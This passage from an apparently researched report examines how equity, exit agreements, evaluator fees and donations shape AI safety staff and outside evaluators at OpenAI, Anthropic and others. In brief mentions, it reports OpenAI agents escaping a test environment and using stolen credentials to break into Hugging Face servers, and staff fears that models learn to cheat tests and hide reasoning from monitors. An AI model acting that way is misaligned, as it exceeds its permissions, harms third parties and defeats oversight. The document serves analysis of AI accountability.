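The OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every company contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*.

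US senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and the outcome of any SEC investigations since 2023. Neither side appears to have published a reply. AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing policies at AI companies, reports that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

By March 2026, the SEC was giving less priority to its rule against obstructing whistleblowers, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC still fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker under that rule two months later, over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting to the agency. The SEC may have dropped the OpenAI complaint or may still be investigating it.

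### Terms at OpenAI and other developers now

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised around January 2026, lets staff report any good-faith concern that its products could harm customers, third parties or society. It defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among developers of the most advanced models. It is unclear whether OpenAI has also given up the powers over vested units in its holding company's documents, but former employees took part in its October 2025 tender offer, which suggests that it had not generally excluded them.

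OpenAI has also made it less costly to leave early. In December 2025 it told staff that it was ending its six-month vesting cliff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, according to a former employee interviewed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

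Anthropic's standard agreements also used to include non-disparagement terms. According to AIWI, Anthropic has removed them and said that it would not enforce the old ones against employees who raise safety concerns. This promise is narrower than OpenAI's, so a former employee who wants to criticise Anthropic's business practices might still hesitate. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic tied these terms to vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

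Much less is known about other developers' exit terms. In an undated appeal, AIWI wrote that AI companies other than OpenAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. At a listed company such as Google, excluding former staff from a tender offer would be a weak threat, because they can sell their vested shares on the stock market. Anthropic's former staff will be able to do the same once their lock-ups end.

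### A threat that OpenAI never carried out

OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested equity is consistent with the threat having worked very well. A company only needs to carry out such a threat against people who defy it, and Vox found that most departing employees gave in. The threat could work even if employees thought OpenAI was unlikely to carry it out. For someone with $2 million of vested units who saw a 5% chance of losing them, refusing to sign had an expected cost of $100,000. Many people would sign to avoid that, especially if they had no criticism in mind yet. They might regret it years later, after learning of something they wanted to criticise.

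It is harder to tell how much criticism the agreements prevented. Beth Barnes, who signed one, went on to lead research at METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. She did not recall worrying about financial penalties and had assumed the clause allowed reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, people held back criticism more because of confidentiality agreements and the fear that a developer might stop collaborating or make life harder for their colleagues. She had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought some people might have felt quite constrained and others might never have noticed the clause.

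These accounts are useful, but people often underestimate how much their interests affect them, as the agents in the E-Settle experiment did. A better test would compare what former staff said in public before and after OpenAI released them from the agreements. The twelve who tried to join Musk's lawsuit are a small fraction of the 500 or more who may have signed, which suggests that most had little to say or other reasons to keep quiet. Even a large rise in criticism would be hard to interpret, because the news about the agreements also made people angry.

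The case provides even less evidence about assessors who stayed at OpenAI. Employees normally received the exit papers only when they left, and many first learned of the terms from the press. One who resigned in June 2024 told colleagues they had been "shocked and angered" by the news. The threat couldn't have affected the safety reports of assessors who didn't know about it. Those who stayed had other financial reasons to avoid annoying managers, such as unvested equity and the hope of promotion, but the leaked documents contain no evidence of how these affected their work. The publicity may even have made some of them more cautious, because they now knew the company had given itself the power to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

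## Who left AI companies, who stayed and who spoke, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, six months before Piper made public the exit agreements that put pressure on departing employees. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Fortune (2025) reported that he returned five days after his removal, following pressure from employees and investors.

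The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The buyers would probably have withdrawn or paid much less if most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

This doesn't prove that people signed for the money. Some were loyal to Altman, some were angry that the directors had explained very little, and some felt pressure from colleagues who had already signed. Signing also carried fairly little financial risk, because Microsoft offered OpenAI's employees jobs at matching pay. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to remove Altman. More than nine in ten employees signed, which leaves few non-signers for comparison. If recent hires with no shares to sell signed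 as readily as colleagues with millions of dollars in shares, money was probably not the main reason, but nobody has published data matching signatures to shareholdings.

### Employee shareholders and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they lost because the staff sided with him. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, sees a similar weakness at Anthropic, where many employees also have votes as shareholders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the choice of the other three. But all seven founders, together with a majority of shareholder votes, can dissolve the trust.

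Tallarita said that the founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its control. Suppose the trust's directors want to hold back a new model for two months of extra tests. The trustees have no financial interest in the outcome, but the employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity. If the delay lowered the share price by 5%, the employees would lose $11.6 billion, or about $2.2 million each on average.

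But the founders may not need the employees' votes, because they already control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the same weights apply to a vote on the trust, the seven founders could dissolve it by themselves if they all agreed, and any one of them could prevent that, whatever the staff wanted. Employees' votes would be decisive only if the rules for this vote gave the founders less weight.

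The staff could still have a lot of influence without deciding the vote. The founders would find it awkward to dissolve a safety trust if the people who build the models openly opposed them, and the 2023 letter showed how quickly a threat of mass resignation can reverse a decision. But Anthropic employees who threatened to quit in defence of the trust would be putting their equity at risk, whereas the signers of the 2023 letter were protecting theirs.

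The employees with the most votes may also be unusually willing to do this, since the special class of voting shares goes mainly to those who have pledged the most to charity. Whether they would side with the trust depends on whether they care more about its purpose or the value of their donations. Anthropic has had no public dispute of this kind. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped them delay the release of the Mythos model for several months, and that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time.

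### Jacob Coxon's two holdings

Someone who resigns alone has much less power than 700 people acting together, but their equity can be better evidence of their motives. The best-known example is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 115 million views.

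Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He has not disclosed the size of his grant. A grant worth $2 million at the April 2026 tender offer price of $25.91 a share would have covered about 77,000 shares. On an even four-year schedule, an eighth of them, worth about $800,000 at the November listing price, would have vested after six months.

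In this example, Coxon could have earned $800,000 by delaying his resignation for two months. He knew Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so he had good reason to expect the equity to be valuable. Giving up that money makes his warning a costly signal, and his timing is hard to explain by a desire for profit. The sacrifice is weaker evidence that he was right, because people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

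Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before other teams adjust its behaviour, and was not an assessor. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that colleagues did not know him as especially vocal about safety, and that a friend had once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world. Coxon did not claim to have found a hidden flaw, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was repeating in public what researchers already discussed in private. His case therefore shows that unvested equity failed to keep one worried employee at work, but it can't show how equity affects a safety report.

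He had worked at OpenAI for most of the previous three years and kept his equity when he left. His post accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, so he was criticising a company he partly owned. This counts against the view that vested shares buy silence. But the shares may have made it easier for him to give up the Anthropic grant, since OpenAI was by then worth more than a trillion dollars.

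At a Stanford University event on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon whether the shares undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes Coxon's answer: "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." He added that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He did not name the organisations and has never disclosed what the shares are worth.

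The exchange at Stanford shows how hard it is to judge a critic by what they own. Coxon looked selfless for giving up one holding and greedy for keeping another, although he had said the same things about both companies. He also told the audience he was unsure whether he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

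### Safety staff who resigned

The most relevant departures are those of people who assessed models or led safety research, and OpenAI lost many such people in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed eight other departures, including that of co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the exit agreement that spring, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

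One former employee estimated that almost half the group left within months, while the company's shares were rising quickly in value. His figure depends on whom he counted, but even if only a quarter left, equity had not been enough to keep the team together.

Several of those who left, including Leike and Schulman, moved to Anthropic. Coxon did the same in 2026 because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously. Someone who moves to a rival can receive a new equity grant there while keeping their vested shares in the old company. When several developers want to hire a researcher, equity may do more to keep that person in the industry than at one company. Because people can keep their old shares, an assessor at Anthropic may also own shares in OpenAI, and could gain if a harsh report about one developer helped the other.

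Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not explain exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* adds that he described frequent pressure to set aside what matters most.

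Sharma has not said what equity he owned. As the head of a research team, he had almost certainly passed the six-month vesting cliff, so he probably left with some vested shares and gave up his unvested ones. He could have sold some of the vested shares in Anthropic's tender offer two months later, or kept them and profited from the listing. His shares may have been a reason his letter was vague about the company, but he may equally have been respecting confidentiality or have had no specific complaint.

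Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an outside evaluator. He later wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human, and that "we may not survive this". No public source gives his equity holdings.

David Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 and led the writing of the safety reports it publishes with each major launch. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and that its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

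After three years, about three quarters of an ordinary four-year grant would have vested, so Robinson probably had far less to lose by resigning than a new employee with the same grant. He blamed the company's culture, especially the extreme confidence of very successful people. That confidence resembles the shared optimism in Bénabou's model, and large gains on equity could well increase it. But successful people with no shares can be overconfident too, and Robinson did not accuse colleagues of changing a safety report to protect their money.

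### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had dismissed three researchers. The press soon identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom assessed the safety of OpenAI's models. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can detect a model's dangerous intentions by reading its written reasoning. Wang helped lead the programme that builds structured arguments about whether a model is safe enough to use.

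Their dismissal followed a serious accident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was the technical contact. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company cited his communication with METR as the reason for dismissing him, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

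OpenAI's first statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. The researchers answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each gave a different account:

- Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation.
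- Balesni had discussed a possible agreement between AI companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had kept his managers informed.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to end this access when she no longer needed it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

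They also denied leaking information to the press. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders replied that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to work with external assessors. They did not describe the further breach, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also did not say whether it had told the researchers what it was.

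Outsiders can't settle this dispute. A company may have good legal and personal reasons for keeping an investigation private, and it would be entitled to dismiss staff who leaked important secrets. But silence would also help a company that wanted to remove critics.

The letter does not mention equity. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025 and the other two had also joined fairly recently, so most of an ordinary four-year grant would not yet have vested. OpenAI had ended its vesting cliff by then, so they had probably earned some shares but lost more when they were dismissed. If so, a large unvested stake had not stopped them from risking their managers' goodwill. In the weeks before the dismissals, Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

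They were not disloyal in the ordinary sense. In their letter, they expressed pride in OpenAI and respect for its staff, and they ended with the slogan that OpenAI is nothing without its people, which employees had posted in support of Altman in 2023. They seem to have been loyal to the company's stated mission. Pay can give people a reason to stay, but it may do little to make them agree with managers about what the mission requires.

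The dismissals may have a larger effect on those who kept their jobs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang warning remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If the safety lead in the earlier example responded to the news by raising their estimate of the risk of dismissal from 5% to 10%, their expected loss through dismissal would double to $600,000. This could happen even if OpenAI dismissed the three for proper reasons, because colleagues who don't know what the offence was can't be sure how to avoid it.

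### Criticism from people who stayed

Many employees with equity have criticised their companies without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to help slow the automated development of AI. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. Wang guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all employees at these companies.

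A petition of this kind puts less of a shareholder's money at risk than a warning about one model. If every developer slows down together, no company loses customers to a faster rival, and share prices may hold up fairly well. Signers are also much less likely to be dismissed, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss 394 people at once. The petition is therefore weak evidence that the same employees would speak up alone about a flaw in their own company's next product.

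On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that senior employees were the most worried, and that companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

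These were leading assessors, and they wrote this about ten weeks before a stock market listing that was likely to make them very rich. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan could have worried investors, so it is good evidence that equity does not stop everyone from speaking out. But Anthropic's chief executive had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and four days after Coxon's post he published an essay calling for slower progress. Employees who share the chief executive's view run little risk of dismissal for saying so. A harder test would be a public statement that Anthropic was wrong to release a particular model, or that one of its safety reports was too favourable.

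Other employees organised in private. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta used group chats and dinners to discuss how to raise awareness of the risks, according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Six people said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards.

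This led to the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September. She suggested that employees thinking of resigning also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Acting together could partly offset the pressure from unvested equity. An employee who objects alone may lose millions, but a company that dismissed a whole team would lose the people it needs to build and test its next model. However, this leverage works only if the company believes that employees might leave, and large unvested grants make that less believable.

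*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared on 24 November, five days after Anthropic listed, and drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees questioned whether the strongest internal models were safe to release, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. One fear was that training which rewards models for passing tests also teaches them to cheat. Another was that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees worried that executives would put profits before safety. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a high cost, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

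The sources spoke anonymously, less than two months after the dismissals at OpenAI. This is consistent with staff fearing punishment more than a fall in the share price. Anonymity makes a source much less likely to lose their job and unvested equity, but it doesn't protect the value of their shares if the warning lowers the price. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price that day, though there may have been other reasons. People also speak anonymously because of confidentiality agreements, which would bind them even if they owned no shares.

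### Low turnover at Anthropic

Before 2026, few employees had publicly resigned from Anthropic over AI risk. The Wall Street Journal described Coxon as one of the first people to leave the company for that reason, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Benson, whose firm trades in Anthropic's shares, attributes Anthropic's low turnover to the equity employees would give up by leaving.

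OpenAI's experience suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Its staff also hold very valuable equity, but Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten other senior people who left in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, the chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer. Anthropic's employees may be more likely to stay because they trust their leaders more, or because those who chose Anthropic for its caution have no obvious company to move to.

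Fast growth can also hide the loss of experienced people. If 94 of the roughly 940 people who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024 had since left, the company would have lost a tenth of its most experienced staff, but those departures would equal less than 2% of its present workforce. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a retention rate for its safety teams, which would be more useful here than a company-wide rate.

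The IPO lock-up stops many Anthropic employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Low turnover up to December 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what safety staff will do once they can afford to leave.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

The table brings together the main cases. "Probably" marks an inference from how long someone had worked at the company.

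| Who | Role | Equity | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 700 OpenAI employees, 2023 | All kinds of staff | A large share sale was pending | Threatened to leave unless Altman returned |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Undisclosed, probably partly vested | Resigned with a general warning |
| Joe Benton, 2026 | Anthropic safety team | Undisclosed | Joined METR and later warned of extinction |
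| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Pretraining at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Gave up his Anthropic grant, kept OpenAI shares and later pledged their value | Resigned and criticised both companies |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | OpenAI safety researchers | Undisclosed, probably mostly unvested | Criticised risks while employed, then disputed their dismissal |
| David Robinson, 2026 | Led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | Undisclosed, probably mostly vested | Resigned and criticised its culture |
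| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, 2026 | Lead safety teams at Anthropic | Undisclosed | Stayed and publicly supported some of Coxon's claims |

Counting how many of these people spoke despite having equity would reveal very little, because the table includes only people who spoke, like Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers. In a safety team of 100, two people might resign with public warnings, ten might leave quietly, 20 might stay only until more of their shares vest and 68 might be content. In another team of 100, two might resign with the same warnings and 98 might be content. Newspapers would report the same two resignations from each team, although equity is keeping a fifth of the first team from leaving and nobody in the second.

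People who leave quietly are also hard to classify. Some may be protecting shares they still own, while others are tired, have found a better job or think the company is doing well. Employees who stay may be silent because they are content, or because they are unhappy and have good reason to hide that they are staying for the money.

Missing information about equity makes the problem worse. Of the people in the table, only Coxon has said clearly what had vested, and he has not given an amount. To estimate the effect of equity, a researcher would need to know the holdings of the whole team, including those who said nothing, and would then have to separate the effect of money from that of seniority. Long-serving staff tend to own more equity, but they also know more about the models and have more influence inside the company. A senior researcher who does not go to the press may be protecting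 their equity, or may have raised the concern directly with the chief executive.

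## How developers' money reaches outside evaluators

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that takes no payment from AI companies. Outside evaluators like METR do not depend on a developer for salaries or unvested equity, but a developer's money can still reach them through fees, computing credits, research funding, donations from the developer's staff, or offers to hire them or buy their organization. They also need access to unreleased models, which only the developer can give them.

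### Fees for testing

OpenAI offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It pays in cash, in credits for using its models, or both. Some assessors decline payment, and OpenAI says no payment depends on the results.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people or work against their developers, generally charges the market rate. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives four rules for limiting the resulting conflicts:

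- Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.
- Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The ban on investments became more important in January 2026, when Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Philanthropy had funded some of its earlier work, including through a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. A for-profit company can sell shares to investors, so without the ban a developer could buy part of the organisation that tests its models.

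SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no funding from others. It states in each public report which arrangement applied.

These rules stop a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but they don't stop it from hiring someone else next time. Suppose an evaluator does four assessments a year for one developer at $400,000 each. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss over the next year is

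0.20 × 4 × $400,000 = $320,000

even though no fee depended on a result. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same problem, because factories could choose a more lenient auditor the following year. An evaluator with many clients could easily afford to lose one, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* adds that many assessor organisations are small, which makes them more vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess.

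### Free access and computing credits

METR gets its funding from foundations, individual donors and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are small pieces of text, and companies charge for the use of a model by the number of tokens it processes. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt all of this work.

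Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish between resources that an evaluator controls and resources that a provider can take back. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but computing credits as only partly under its control. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the necessary resources never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to test a model harshly without risking access. The distinction is still useful, because a developer who dislikes a report may be able to cancel credits immediately, while a donor usually can't take back a grant it has already paid.

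METR can test some models without anyone's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published since March 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR also sometimes tests other companies' models without the companies' involvement, but only after release, when it is too late to influence the decision to release them.

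METR has been unusually open about how its need for access affects its work. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and a lot of private information, so that it could judge whether AI agents inside these companies might start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the project in several ways:

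- Any company could withdraw silently before it had approved the release of its private information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.
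- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR was deciding which claims were weak while hoping to repeat the exercise with the same companies later in the year, although an evaluator with no ties to them might also have left out weak and irrelevant claims. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But the contract terms OpenAI published in November 2025 still required an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

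In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire study its internal models and safety work. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team and choose which staff they speak to. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest too, because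 its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

The prospect of better access later may influence assessors more than the present limits do. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and that the two plan to follow this with about eight weeks of deeper access in early 2027. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment. Transluce and METR will therefore probably be writing about OpenAI while they wait for it to confirm their next projects. Apollo's agreement gives it some protection against pressure. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

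### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Epoch got most of its money from philanthropic grants, and its paper on the benchmark didn't mention OpenAI.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work or could see much of the material.

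After criticism on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that the group had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about its partnership with OpenAI. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

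Epoch promised to tell contributors to future projects about funding and data access before they took part. It also began preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. If a model solved 25% of the other problems but only 4 of these 50 (8%), outsiders would have reason to suspect that it had learned some of the answers in advance.

Epoch's silence about OpenAI's funding damaged trust in the FrontierMath score. For six weeks, readers thought OpenAI had nothing to do with the test, and they learned otherwise on the day OpenAI used it to advertise o3. Epoch's contract required it to keep quiet about the funding, whatever its researchers thought of OpenAI. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch made them easier in order to please its funder.

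### Donations from people who own the shares

METR has become stricter about donations from developers' employees. In a fundraising post that appears to date from 2025, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. By 2026 METR had banned them. METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies, which also rules out gifts employees direct through a charitable fund.

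METR gives no reason there for the ban, but the rise in share prices probably made the old limit look too generous. METR recently secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Under the old rule, up to about $35 million of that could have come from people whose wealth depended on the companies METR assesses. With so much money available from other donors, METR could also better afford to refuse theirs.

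AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, still accepts such donations. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to develop standards for outside audits of AI companies and persuade companies to accept them. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists donors including foundations, individuals, an AI insurance company, and several current and former non-executive employees of leading developers. No developer is on the list and no donor provides most of the funding, but five developers have offered free credits. Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) quotes Brundage describing the employee donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

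This is a reasonable defence, since an employee who wanted to protect a developer from scrutiny would be unlikely to fund a campaign to have it audited. AVERI also doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, so it has fewer findings it could soften. But it helps decide what auditors should check, and if its donors' shares fell sharply, it might lose some of its income when the companies most needed auditing.

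Anthropic's listing could make this kind of dependence much more common. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and many early employees have made pledges too. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities are already talking to potential donors at AI companies, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. If Anthropic's staff gave just 1% of their estimated $232 billion of equity to AI safety groups, they would give $2.3 billion, more than 30 times what METR raised in six months.

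Donors often give shares instead of cash to reduce their taxes. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their income and avoid the tax they would owe on the gain if they sold the shares first. The charity therefore often has a promise of shares rather than dollars.

Suppose an early Anthropic employee pledges shares worth $1 million at the listing price to a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company's three-for-one match brings the gift to $4 million. Its value would have fallen to a low of $3.56 million six days after the listing and risen to $6.07 million by 4 December. A nonprofit that planned to hire eight people with the gift might have had to cut that to seven, then found it could afford twelve. It could sell the shares once it received them, but the lock-up will delay many gifts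 until spring 2027.

The nonprofit has more to lose from offending donors than from a fall in the share price. If it expects $20 million in gifts of Anthropic stock and publishes a report that lowers the price by 5%, it loses $1 million. If the report offends the donors so much that they choose other charities, the nonprofit loses all $20 million. The founders have not said which organisations will receive their money, so even a nonprofit that has never received any from them may hesitate to criticise Anthropic. Some donors may instead give more to an organisation because it was willing to criticise their employer.

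An evaluator that refuses donations from a developer's employees can still depend partly on the developer's share price through donors who invested in the company. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part, according to the company's announcement. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also funds METR. Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supports AVERI. All three were rich before Anthropic existed and give to many causes, so their grants probably depend much less on its shares than an employee's donations would. A large increase in donations from Anthropic staff could also help METR indirectly, if it covered other safety groups' costs and left METR's current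 donors with more to give.

### Job offers and takeovers

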